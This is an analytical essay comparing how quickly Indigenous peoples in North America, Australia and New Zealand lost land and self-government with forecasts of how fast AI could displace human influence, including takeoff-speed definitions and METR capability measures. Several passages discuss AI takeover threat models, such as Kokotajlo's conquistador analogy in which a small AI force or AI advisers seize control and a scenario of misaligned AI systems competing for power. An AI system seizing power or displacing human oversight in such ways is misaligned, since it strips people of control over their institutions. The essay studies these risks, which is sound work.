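# The pace of colonial dispossession and the possible speed of AI transitions

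## What is being compared, and why speed matters

From the seventeenth century onward, European settlers in North America, and later in Australia and New Zealand, took most of the land of the peoples who already lived there and much of those peoples' power to govern it. This is dispossession, whether it came by force, by law or by purchase under pressure. Some of the dispossessed peoples later won back part of their land and self-government through political movements, lawsuits and negotiated settlements. These efforts usually took decades and often outlasted the people who began them. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now expect humans in general to lose influence to AI systems, and several of them think it could happen quickly. Speed matters because this change may take years, while protection for a weaker people has historically taken generations.

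The comparison uses two measurements. Loss time is the number of years from the start of serious pressure on a people to the loss of most of its land or influence. Recovery time is the number of years from a loss to a judgment, statute or settlement that restores part of it. A generation here means about 25 years. Both measurements depend on what counts as a loss, which a few legal terms help define.

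### Treaties, reservations and land claims

In a typical colonial treaty, an Indigenous people gave up a large territory in return for payments, a promise of protection and a guarantee of the land it kept. The two sides often understood the bargain differently. The British Crown and many Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840. In the English text, the chiefs ceded sovereignty and kept possession of their lands. In the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they granted the Crown a governorship and kept their own chieftainship.

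A reservation (in Canada, a reserve) is land that a people kept when it ceded the rest, or that a government later set aside for it. In the United States, the federal government usually holds this land in trust, and the tribe governs much of what happens there. A land claim is a demand that a state recognise a people's right to land it never gave up, or remedy a taking that broke a treaty or law. Claimants pursue these demands in court or through negotiation. Since 1973, Canada has negotiated "comprehensive" agreements over unceded land, commonly called modern treaties.

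A people can own land without governing it, or govern land it does not own. An owner can farm the land, lease it or sell it. A government makes the law there, taxes, polices and settles disputes, a power lawyers call sovereignty. Alaska Native corporations own about 44 million acres under a 1971 statute, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that land of this kind is not "Indian country", which leaves tribal governments little power to tax or regulate on it. In eastern Oklahoma, by contrast, non-members own most of the land inside the Muscogee (Creek) reservation, but the Court held in 2020 that the reservation still exists and that the state cannot prosecute tribal citizens for major crimes there. A people's standing is its recognised right to own land, sue, negotiate and govern itself.

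The distinction carries over to AI. It is easy to picture a future in which humans own a great deal and decide very little.

### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known account of such a future is *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Most writing on AI catastrophe describes a sudden event, such as a misused weapon or an AI system that seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any such event, and without any AI system seeking power.

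*Gradual Disempowerment* begins by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do, though it admits they do so imperfectly. People partly steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. The paper suggests that a larger reason is that the systems need people in order to run. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it, so firms have to hire people and then sell to them. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Customs and ideologies need people to carry them on, and the most destructive ones have tended to disappear along with the communities that held them.

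AI weakens that dependence wherever it does the job better or more cheaply. This can happen even if nobody wants it, because firms that keep a person in every decision lose business to firms that don't, and states that hold back fall behind their rivals. As income moves from wages to AI, governments rely less on their citizens' taxes. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-rich "rentier states", which can afford to be less responsive to their citizens because they rely less on taxing them. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If a government taxes AI profits and uses the proceeds to support everyone, people keep their income but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them.

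Kulveit and colleagues separate two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, while their share of economic and political influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think either loss could be effectively irreversible. They support the proposed mechanism with analogy and economic theory, and nobody has observed the process run to its end. A version of the argument, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through peer review at a leading machine-learning conference, which suggests little more than that specialists found it worth debating.

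The paper's one developed Indigenous example is in its discussion of culture. Kulveit and colleagues write that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more expressive than ever: modern tools have allowed more elaborate traditional art, digital media have spread cultural knowledge further, and ties between tribes have strengthened. Yet these cultures remain marginal within the modern states around them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human culture as a whole might become similarly marginal beside a culture made mostly by AI.

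The example illustrates relative disempowerment fairly well, since it shows that a people can flourish and be productive while having little influence. But Kulveit and colleagues describe only the end state, and do not discuss how long these peoples took to reach it or what happened to them on the way. Colonial governments seized land, removed whole nations and put children in boarding schools that punished them for speaking their languages. Indigenous artists were not out-competed, so the example gives little support to the claim that competition alone can make a productive people marginal.

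### Who else has made the comparison

Other writers on AI risk have drawn on the history of conquest. The most cited is probably Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2020 essay treats the conquistadors as a precedent for takeover by a small force. In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel, who has long worked in AI-safety grantmaking, asks what the weaker side could have done. She looks at the Mexica (usually called the Aztecs), the Māori and Aboriginal Australians.

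Zabel's comparison of Aboriginal Australians and the Māori is the useful part for a question about speed. Both peoples suffered catastrophic violence and loss of land, but she judges that Aboriginal Australians fared noticeably worse. Britain treated Australia as *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, and so recognised no one to make a treaty with. The Māori also lost the great majority of their land, but they kept some legal recognition and more political cohesion. Zabel attributes the difference partly to the Māori having firearms acquired through trade, sophisticated fortifications and leaders the British could negotiate with. Timing also mattered, because Britain settled New Zealand about fifty years after Australia, when the treatment of Aboriginal people had become a scandal in Britain and a humanitarian movement had formed.

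From this she concludes that a weaker party should close the technological gap fast, coordinate, learn how the stronger side works, and show it how much it would lose in a fight, preferably without fighting. Being worth trading with also helps. This is close to the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the powerful look after the people they need. She thinks the worst outcomes came where disease coincided with early, intense contact, when newcomers arrived to settle or conquer before the people living there had time to trade and learn.

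She acknowledges that this settles little. Even with centuries of hindsight, she finds it hard to say what the Mexica ruler Moctezuma II should have done. When a commenter proposed a quick alliance with the Spanish, like the one that won the neighbouring Tlaxcala some tribute exemptions and the right to bear arms, she answered that the Mexica could not easily have known what the Spanish wanted, especially as Cortés was acting without his king's sanction. She drew on a historical novel, some further reading and conversations with AI systems, and she invites historians to correct her. Her points are hypotheses, some of them good, and the Māori case in particular deserves a proper test.

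Indigenous writers have mostly asked a different question, about what AI is doing to Indigenous peoples now. The Stanford Humanities Center describes a discussion in which the Māori scholar Rangi Matamua asked whether AI will be a revolution for Indigenous peoples or a new coloniser. King (2026) takes the second view in *AI is Anti-Indigenous, Emerging as the New Colonial Force*, written for Sogorea Te' Land Trust, which works to return land to Indigenous care in the San Francisco Bay Area. She also rejects the idea that these systems are intelligent, so she presumably gives little weight to forecasts of superhuman AI. *Memetic Capture* (2026) connects the two questions. It argues that AI systems trained mainly on English-language, Western data make Indigenous languages and oral traditions less visible and less viable, and that this is a "slow-motion version" of what AI could do to human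 culture generally.

Speed comes up in these works only in passing. According to the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, the political scientist Allison Stanger argues that technology firms are repeating past colonisation at a faster pace. She compares the rapid entry of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, into American public life with the East India Company's gradual colonisation of India. Her subject is the power of technology firms and their owners, and she does not discuss AI replacing people. No published study appears to have both measured how fast Indigenous peoples lost and recovered land and compared the result with forecasts for AI.

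The nearest thing to this comparison is a passage by Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI developers. His *The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems that own property will hesitate to seize human property, since each would fear being next. It then reviews historical cases in which a stronger group took everything, or nearly everything. Assadi thinks even the removal of the Cherokees in the 1830s was a mistake that hurt the United States, because it taught other tribes to distrust American offers. He worries most about sudden meetings between groups with very unequal power and no shared legal system. He concludes that property rights for AI would protect humans better the more slowly AI develops, because AI systems would then come under existing law before they outgrew it.

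Time alone probably does not do that much. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Daniel Filan objected to Assadi that once humans produce nothing, AI systems that still do useful work could cut humans out without thinking themselves at risk. Assadi replied that those systems will expect to become obsolete too. That gives them a reason for caution, but only if they look far ahead and see themselves in the humans' position.

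Assadi's main example of total expropriation is Tasmania, but he wrongly writes that the Tasmanians died out. Colonists killed many of them and exiled most of the survivors, but their descendants live in Tasmania today and still press for the return of land. The other dispossessed nations in this comparison also still exist. The US government recognises more than 570 tribes, and the Cherokee Nation alone has over 400,000 citizens. A long recovery time is not evidence that a people was slow to act. Indigenous peoples fought, traded, made alliances, petitioned and hired lawyers, in many cases from the first years of pressure. The Cherokee Nation brought its case against Georgia to the US Supreme Court in 1831, years before the army marched its people west.

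### The argument in three steps

The argument under test is that protection for people losing influence to AI would come too late, because protection for Indigenous peoples came slowly and AI may move quickly.

A little arithmetic shows what has to be true for the conclusion to hold. Call any of the three routes to protection (a political movement, litigation, a treaty negotiation) a protective process, and suppose that it takes $P$ years. Let $L$ be the loss time, and let $H$ be the head start, the number of years by which people begin the process before serious pressure arrives. Protection comes before most of the loss only if

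$$P \le H + L.$$

Suppose people need fifty years to complete their response, a figure chosen only for illustration. If the loss takes eighty years, they can begin thirty years after the pressure starts and still finish in time. If it takes ten, they must begin forty years before the pressure starts.

The first step assumes that $P$ would be about as long for people facing AI as it was for Indigenous peoples. Some of those decades may be inherent to lawsuits and negotiations. Others passed because governments stalled or laws kept claimants out of court, and people facing AI might not meet the same obstacles. Indigenous peoples were also usually trying to influence a state in which they had few votes or none, whereas the people who might lose influence to AI still control the votes, the courts and the armies. That ought to shorten $P$. But the firms and governments that gain most from AI will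 be among those deciding, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to use their gains to shape law and public opinion.

The second step rests on the assumption that fast progress in AI means a fast loss of human influence, so that $L$ is small. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, stresses that "gradual" means gradual only by comparison with an overnight takeover, and he reports the writer Benjamin Todd's reading that the process might take 5 to 10 years. Those are informed guesses. However, institutions can be slow to hand over decisions to a technology that is already capable of making them, which would make $L$ longer than the pace of AI research suggests.

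The third step assumes that protection which arrives after the loss is worth little. Indigenous history counts against this, since these nations recovered much of what they hold today long after losing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. The argument needs that second condition, and a short $L$ does not establish it. Indigenous claimants could still win late because people continued to run the states that had dispossessed them, so there were judges to convince, voters to shame, and officials who could change their minds. If AI systems take over running states, people who bring a claim forty years late may find nobody they can persuade.

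## How quickly indigenous peoples lost land and self-government

Many indigenous peoples in North America lost most of their land within 5 to 50 years of the start of dispossession, which usually began when settlers arrived on their territory in large numbers. A campaign or lawsuit to save the land had to succeed within that time. Colonising the whole continent took centuries, though. English colonists founded Jamestown in 1607, and the United States was still taking large blocks of tribal land in the 1890s.

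### The totals and the pace

*Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples* (2021) compares the earliest documented lands of each people in what is now the contiguous United States with the land it holds today. Farrell, Burow and colleagues worked from treaties, court records, federal maps and the nations' own publications. They recorded a people's historical land as every modern county in which it had territory, and used the Census Bureau's boundaries for present-day reservations and other tribal areas.

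Tribal land shrank by 93.9%, from about 7 million square kilometres to about 430,000, if each place is counted once. The better-known figure of 98.9% adds up each people's territory separately, so land that three nations shared counts three times. Of the peoples in the historical records, 42.1% have no land today that a state or the federal government recognises as theirs. The rest hold on average 2.6% of their former area, and half of them hold 0.4% or less.

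These percentages are rough. Counting a whole county overstates the territory of a people that used only one corner of it, while gaps in the records leave out land that other peoples held. The present-day total also includes large statistical areas in Oklahoma where tribes own little of the land. Still, the loss would remain near-total under any plausible correction. The bigger limitation for measuring speed is that Farrell and colleagues compare only two points in time.

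The historian Claudio Saunt's animated map, introduced in Slate's *Interactive Time-Lapse Map* (2014), shows more than 1.5 billion acres passing from Native nations to the United States between 1776 and 1887, an average of about 13.5 million acres a year. Saunt drew on government maps from 1899 that record the treaty or executive order behind each transfer. The treaties often described borders loosely. In 1791, for example, the Cherokees ceded the land around present-day Knoxville by reference to landmarks such as "the mouth of Duck river", which left officials plenty of room to interpret. Saunt thinks the government could not have taken so much land so quickly if it had followed the law more closely and drawn its borders more precisely.

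The dates on such maps need care, because a government may claim land, buy it and control it at quite different times. In the Louisiana Purchase of 1803, for example, Lee's *Accounting for Conquest* (2017) explains that over most of the territory France sold the United States only "preemption", an exclusive right against other colonial powers to acquire the land from its Native owners by purchase or war. The United States gained that right over about 811,000 square miles but could govern perhaps 18,000 of them. Acquiring the rest took 222 cessions between 1804 and 1970, which Lee mapped for Slate's *The True Cost of the Louisiana Purchase* (2017).

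Within that century and a half, a people could lose millions of acres in a day. In November 1804 a Sac and Fox delegation travelled to St. Louis to head off American retaliation for the killing of three squatters. William Henry Harrison, the regional governor, pressed the delegates into signing away 3.6 million acres. In 1874 the government took more than 12 million acres in Montana from the Blackfeet and neighbouring peoples by executive order and paid them nothing.

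Lee's figures also suggest that the pace rose roughly tenfold. In 1803, nearly two centuries after Jamestown, Native nations still held about 406,000 of the 830,000 square miles that the United States claimed east of the Mississippi. Colonists had therefore acquired some 424,000 square miles, a little over 2,000 a year. Over the next 84 years the United States took most of the remaining land in what are now the lower 48 states, at more than 25,000 square miles a year. The comparison is crude and leaves out Spanish and French colonisation, but the rise is too large to be an accident of the method. It also fits the historian Pekka Hämäläinen's argument in *Indigenous Continent* that North America remained "overwhelmingly Indigenous" well into the nineteenth century because Native nations were strong enough to hold off the empires that claimed it.

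### How settlement sped up the taking of land

In the 1790s the United States could not take land at will, because it had little money and a tiny army, and Britain and Spain might ally with the Native nations on its borders. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that an Indian war would cost other Americans a thousand times the value of the disputed settlements in taxes, and that he would sooner send troops against the intruding settlers. Buying land by treaty was cheaper. A 1790 law had already barred anyone from buying land from a Native nation except through a federal treaty. The rule suited many Native governments too. A settler who bought a farm inside a nation's territory might refuse to obey its laws, and enough such sales could leave its government unable to enforce them.

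The settler population then grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Between 1790 and 1871, a county's land was more likely to change hands for the first time in a given decade if settlers lived in a neighbouring county at the start of that decade, even in small numbers. This holds after allowing for settlers in the county itself. It does not prove that the neighbouring settlers caused the cession, since people may have moved to places where they expected land to open up. But the records also show how settlers put pressure on the government.

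Many settlers moved onto land they had not bought. Surveying ceded land took years, and in 1820 the smallest plot for sale, 80 acres, cost $100 in cash. A Massachusetts farm worker then earned about a dollar a day. Families who could not wait or pay settled on unsurveyed public land or across the border on Indian land. The border was often hard to find. An 1807 law let the army evict squatters, but the government rarely used it.

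Squatters also had political influence, which most Native people lacked. In 1830 Congress passed the first of several temporary laws that gave squatters the first right to buy the land they occupied. In 1841 it made this right permanent, letting them buy 160 acres at the minimum price, and the Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers nearly free land. Congress was rewarding people for settling land before the law allowed it, which encouraged others to do the same.

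Railways made the dispossession worse. The Pacific Railroad Act of 1862 funded a line across the Plains partly by granting the builders land along the route, much of which still belonged to Native nations. The act committed the United States to "extinguish as rapidly as may be the Indian Titles" to this land. When the line opened in 1869, part of the route in Nevada still crossed unceded land. The trains then brought settlers into the territories of the large Plains nations.

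By then those nations had much less to bargain with. The federal government had a standing army after the Civil War, and hunters were destroying the bison that fed the Plains peoples. Payments for land had always been low. Crawford's 1840 list for the Senate, *Statement of the purchases of land made from each Indian tribe*, valued the payment for 11.8 million acres ceded in 1795 at $210,000, or less than two cents an acre. The political scientist Arthur Spirling scored the language of agreements made between 1784 and 1911 from conciliatory to harsh and found that it became harsher over the nineteenth century, though wording is only a proxy for what people received. The government also reopened earlier bargains. In some counties it carried out five separate transfers of land, each by treaty, statute or executive order.

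In 1871 Congress ended treaty-making by adding a line to a spending bill declaring that the United States would no longer recognise any tribe as a nation with which it could make treaties. The House of Representatives had resented having to pay for agreements that only the Senate approved. After that, the federal government took land by agreement, statute or presidential order, and tribes had fewer ways to refuse.

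Butler and Gutmann, in *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs*, put the land that tribes held under federal jurisdiction at 155.6 million acres in 1881 and 83.4 million in 1896, a drop of 46% in fifteen years. A third of the 1887 total went in four years. One reason was the Dawes Act of 1887, which divided common land into individual plots and opened much of the rest to settlers. Butler and Gutmann's figures for these years cover only land that tribes held in common, so some of the drop may be plots that had passed to tribal members, many of whom later lost them.

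Indigenous peoples could lose self-government just as quickly. In Indian Territory, now eastern Oklahoma, five large nations (the Cherokee, Chickasaw, Choctaw, Creek and Seminole) still ran their own courts, schools and legislatures in the early 1890s. Congress created a commission in 1893 to persuade them to divide their land, and in 1898 it abolished their courts without their consent. Oklahoma became a state in 1907. In those 14 years the nations' governments lost most of their practical authority, though they survived in reduced form and have since recovered many powers.

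The pace depended heavily on how much settlers wanted the land. In 1838 federal officials were pressing the Native communities of Michigan to move west, but most refused, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people left. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought with savings from earlier treaty payments. Settlers wanted land in Georgia more, and the state and the army forced the Cherokees out.

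*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a similar order of events, in which people first lose their bargaining power and then get bad terms. In the American case, nobody had to plan the whole sequence, because each cession brought settlers to a new border, where they began to push for the land beyond it. However, the settlers had votes and wanted the land for themselves, while AI systems might displace human influence without any such desire, so the resemblance is in how the pressure builds.

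### California, 1846 to about 1870

When American forces took California from Mexico in 1846, perhaps 150,000 Native people lived there. Spanish missions had been taking land and lives along the coast since 1769, but most inland peoples still controlled their own territory. The discovery of gold in January 1848 brought several hundred thousand people to California within a few years.

In 1851 and early 1852, federal commissioners signed 18 treaties with more than 100 Native groups in California, who agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. California's senators opposed the treaties. One of them, John Weller, told the Senate that some of the promised reservations contained gold, and that the whole army could not keep miners out once mining there became profitable. The Senate rejected all 18 treaties in 1852 and kept them secret until 1905. The Native signatories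 lost the land anyway and received nothing for it.

In *The Invasion of America*, published in *Aeon*, Saunt calls the last phase of dispossession, from the mid-nineteenth century to 1890, "rapid and murderous", and describes colonists' slaving expeditions in California after the discovery of gold. A state law of 1850 let settlers force Native people to work for them, and the state paid militias that attacked Native villages. By 1870 about 30,000 Native people remained in California. Dispossession in inland California therefore took no more than 24 years, and for many peoples in the goldfields it took under ten. Blakemore (2026), in *Mapping how the U.S. forcibly took Indigenous lands*, notes that nearly all of the Pacific coast passed to the United States in the 14 years from 1850.

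The commissioners negotiated those 18 treaties in about a year, far faster than any modern treaty. The treaties still failed to win the required approval of the Senate, where the miners' state had two votes and the Native signatories had none.

### Port Phillip, 1835 to about 1850

Port Phillip is the bay on which Melbourne stands. The British gave its name to the surrounding district, which became the colony of Victoria in 1851. In June 1835 John Batman, a grazier from Tasmania, claimed to have bought about 600,000 acres there from Wurundjeri elders in return for blankets, knives, flour and a yearly payment in goods. Two months later the governor in Sydney, Richard Bourke, declared the deal void because the land belonged to the Crown. But in 1836 his government opened the district to settlers, and graziers could soon run stock on Crown land for a licence fee of £10 a year.

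Sheep let settlers take the land very quickly. A few men with a flock could occupy a large area, and the sheep ate the yam daisies, a staple food of the district's Aboriginal peoples. By 1851 about 77,000 settlers and about six million sheep lived there, and graziers held most of the good grassland. Historians usually estimate that at least 10,000 Aboriginal people lived in the district in 1835, after earlier smallpox epidemics. An official estimate in 1853 was about 1,900. Disease, hunger and killings by settlers all contributed to the decline, and historians still disagree about how much each contributed.

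A British House of Commons committee condemned the treatment of Indigenous peoples across the empire in 1837. A chief protector and four assistants began work at Port Phillip in 1839, only four years after Batman's visit. They could report violence and hand out food, but they had no power to remove a grazier or reserve much land. The government closed the protectorate at the end of 1849. Its failure complicates comparisons between how early protection began and how quickly land was lost, because early protection can still achieve little if the people running it lack the authority to stop the taking of land.

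### Mexico, 1519 to 1521

The fastest well-known conquest was that of the Mexica, who ruled an empire of several million people from Tenochtitlan, an island city on the site of Mexico City. Kokotajlo (2020) describes the sequence. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He gathered allies on the way inland, entered the city as a guest and took its ruler, Moctezuma II, hostage. In the summer of 1520 the inhabitants rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses. Cortés regrouped among the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Mexica, and returned in May 1521 to besiege the city. It fell that August, about 28 months after the landing.

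Kokotajlo draws a lesson for AI from this and two other conquests. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513. In each case, he argues, a small force quickly overcame a much larger one despite having only moderately better technology, little initial knowledge of the region and serious internal quarrels. He credits the conquerors' experience of strategy and diplomacy as well as their weapons. On this view, an AI system would not need godlike inventions or most of the world's resources to take control. He acknowledged that he was not a historian and had written the essay mainly from encyclopedia articles. After reading three long histories, he said his original claims held up.

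Critics, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, answered that European diseases explain much of the conquerors' success, because a society that has lost most of its people can no longer organise a defence. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean. He also argued that an empire that lost nine-tenths of its people would not lose much more than nine-tenths of its strength, so the Spaniards would still have been vastly outmatched.

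The timing of the epidemic supports parts of both positions. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after the Spaniards had taken Moctezuma hostage and fled the city, so it cannot explain their early successes. But it killed Moctezuma's successor and many of the city's defenders before the siege. Central Mexico eventually lost perhaps 90% of its people, but this took about a century and came mostly after the conquest. Barnett's objection is therefore strong for the siege but weaker for the hostage-taking. Kokotajlo's reply about strength is weak because an epidemic can deprive an army of commanders and supplies at the same time, so the army's power may fall much faster than its numbers.

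Local allies matter at least as much. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops at the final assault, alongside between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, which undercuts the image of a few hundred men conquering millions. For the Tlaxcalans, this was their own war against the Mexica, fought with useful foreign partners. Kokotajlo accepts the importance of diplomacy and warns that people with AI advisers might defeat people without them, and that the advisers might end up in charge. The Tlaxcalans did come under Spanish rule afterwards. The rivalry between firms and between states described in *Gradual Disempowerment* gives AI a similar opening.

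The analogy still depends on several things going wrong, and *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, sets out some of them. Developers must have failed to give AI systems the goals they intended, several such systems must be competing, and some of them must expect to fall behind the others. These assumptions fit a sudden seizure of power better than a gradual loss of influence.

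In both Mexico and Peru, a small Spanish force could remove the rulers quickly, but taking over land and everyday government was much slower. The Mexica lost their capital, empire and independence in 1521, but indigenous towns across central Mexico kept their own councils and much of their farmland for generations. Spanish estates absorbed that land mostly as epidemics emptied the villages. In Peru, Spanish rule was not secure until 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, because Inca resistance continued and the conquerors fought one another.

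### Loss times compared

The periods below start when settlers, soldiers or officials began to press seriously for the land. Counting from first contact would add decades or centuries to many of them, because Native nations often traded with Europeans for generations on equal or better terms. The Minnesota dates come from Treaties Matter's *Major Land Cessions in Minnesota Treaties* (2017), which lists Dakota cessions in 1837, 1851 and 1858 and Ojibwe cessions between 1837 and 1866. Most of the other end dates could be set a few years earlier or later.

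The cases over-represent fast losses because they include the best-known collapses. Some peoples held out much longer. The Cherokees first ceded land in 1721, more than a century before the army removed them, and the Pueblo peoples of New Mexico still live in towns that their ancestors occupied before the Spanish arrived. The table therefore cannot give an average speed, but it shows that peoples on several continents, under different laws, lost most of their land within one or two generations.

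Dispossession took longer across whole continents than for individual peoples, largely because settlers reached different peoples at different times. Peoples further west therefore had warning. The Lakota had decades to learn what had happened to nations in the east, and they used some of that time to acquire horses and guns and to expand their own territory. If AI spreads through most countries at about the same time, few people will get such warning, and the figures for individual peoples will be the better guide to the pace of change.

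| People or region | Period | Loss time | Main loss by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexica, central Mexico | 1519–1521 | 2 years | Capital, empire and independence; land went more slowly |
| Five nations of Indian Territory | 1893–1907 | 14 years | Most powers of government and common ownership of land |
| Peoples of Port Phillip, Australia | 1835–c. 1850 | 15 years | Most of the good grassland |
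| Ngāi Tahu, New Zealand | 1844–1864 | 20 years | Nearly all of their land, through Crown purchases |
| Dakota, Minnesota | 1837–1858 | 21 years | Nearly all of their land in Minnesota |
| Inland peoples of California | 1846–c. 1870 | 24 years | Nearly all of their land |
| Ojibwe, Minnesota | 1837–1866 | 29 years | Most of their land in Minnesota |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | 1803–c. 1834 | 31 years | Almost the whole island |
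| Sac and Fox, upper Mississippi | 1804–1842 | 38 years | Their land in Illinois, Missouri and Iowa |
| Lakota, northern Plains | 1851–1889 | 38 years | Most of the territory the United States had recognised |
| Inca state, Peru | 1532–1572 | 40 years | Independence and central government |
| All Māori, New Zealand | 1840–c. 1890 | 50 years | More than 80% of their land, including areas the Crown confiscated in the 1860s |
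| Australia as a whole | 1788–c. 1900 | About 110 years | Most land that settlers could farm or graze |
| Louisiana Territory | 1804–1970 | 166 years | 576 million acres, in 222 cessions |
| Contiguous United States | 1607–c. 1890 | About 280 years | All but a few per cent of the land |

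## How quickly AI could displace human influence

Most of the individual peoples compared above lost the bulk of their land or independence within 2 to 50 years. People have not suffered a comparable loss to AI, so its speed can only be forecast. Researchers usually discuss this as "takeoff speed", meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or how quickly it transforms the economy. They disagree about how fast takeoff would be and about what counts as "slow".

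### What counts as a slow takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the older definitions of takeoff speed, based on the time between the first machine with roughly human general ability and one far superior to any person. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Both the start and the end of a takeoff are hard to date, because a system can be superhuman at chess or programming and poor at much else.

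*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead defines takeoff speed by economic growth. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas the world economy now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double. Even a slow takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world has seen. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the best one. He thought someone would build very powerful AI, enough to raise growth to perhaps 50% a year, before anyone built incredibly powerful AI, and guessed that years would separate the two.

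The same takeoff can therefore be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, Tom Davidson instead measured takeoff by how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, he estimated about three years, with significantly superhuman systems less than a year later. The blog compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though its slope is gradual from one millimetre to the next.

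Economic output could also be a late signal. People might lose control of an army, a ministry or the AI companies before AI had added much to growth, and Christiano's test would not detect the loss.

### Three scenarios

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems go from assisting people to doing most economic, administrative and intellectual work. It could be fast (under about three years), decade-long or slow (several decades). These durations are round numbers, but each roughly matches losses compared above. The fast transition is similar in length to the conquest of the Mexica, the decade-long one to the end of self-government in Indian Territory, and the slow one to the land losses of the Lakota and the Māori.

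**The fast transition** depends on AI doing AI research. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), from the Oxford research group Forethought, describes this mechanism in some detail. It starts when AI systems can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. Better software then gets more research out of each chip, and that research produces better software, so the loop can run without new chips.

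Whether it speeds up or dies away depends on a number they call $r$, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Write $S$ for software efficiency and $E$ for total effort. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, then in the simplest version

$$\frac{dE}{dt} \propto S, \qquad S \propto E^{\,r}.$$

Each doubling of $S$ then takes $2^{(1-r)/r}$ times as long as the one before. If $r$ is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is 1.2, each takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. If $r$ is 0.8, each takes about 19% longer, so progress slows.

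Eth and Davidson think $r$ is more likely above 1 than below it, based on past progress in several branches of AI, though the evidence is thin. A common objection is that researchers need computing power for experiments, so a million extra AI researchers sharing the same chips would add little. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power would probably not limit progress until late in the process, because good researchers can learn more from smaller experiments. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden give a probability of about 60% that the loop compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it compresses more than ten.

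A transition within three years would require firms and governments to hand over work almost as soon as AI could do it. That is easier to imagine for accounting or drafting regulations than for nursing or construction, because a new system can start office work the day a customer buys access. Most decisions about an economy and a state are made in offices, so people could lose a lot of influence while still doing most physical work.

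**The decade-long transition** begins with similarly rapid progress in AI, but factories and customers take longer to catch up. Chip plants and the power stations that supply data centres take several years to build. A hospital that buys a capable system still has to change its records, staffing and insurance before the system is much use. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) argue in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI could eventually speed up physical production too, first by directing human workers and later through robots that build more robots. The robots would need time to multiply. Competition between firms then displaces human influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

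In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect something close to **the slow transition**. They argue that inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for one large electric motor. The gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and retrained their workers, which took nearly forty years from the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI's large effects to take decades. They also expect people to stay in charge, with more and more human work consisting of specifying and supervising what AI does, so on their view a long transition need not end in a loss of human influence.

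### Three clocks

People who disagree about which scenario is likeliest often cite evidence about different things: what AI can do, how widely people use it, or how much influence people have lost to it. These can change at very different speeds. In the Louisiana Territory, the United States bought a claim long before it acquired most of the land. AI test scores are closer to the claim than to the land, because they measure only what AI can do. Researchers have measurements of capability and use, but none of influence.

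### What AI can do

The best-known measure of AI capability comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its method. METR starts with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of them, recording how long they take. It then gives the tasks to an AI system and fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the system can manage, and the system itself usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

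Time horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

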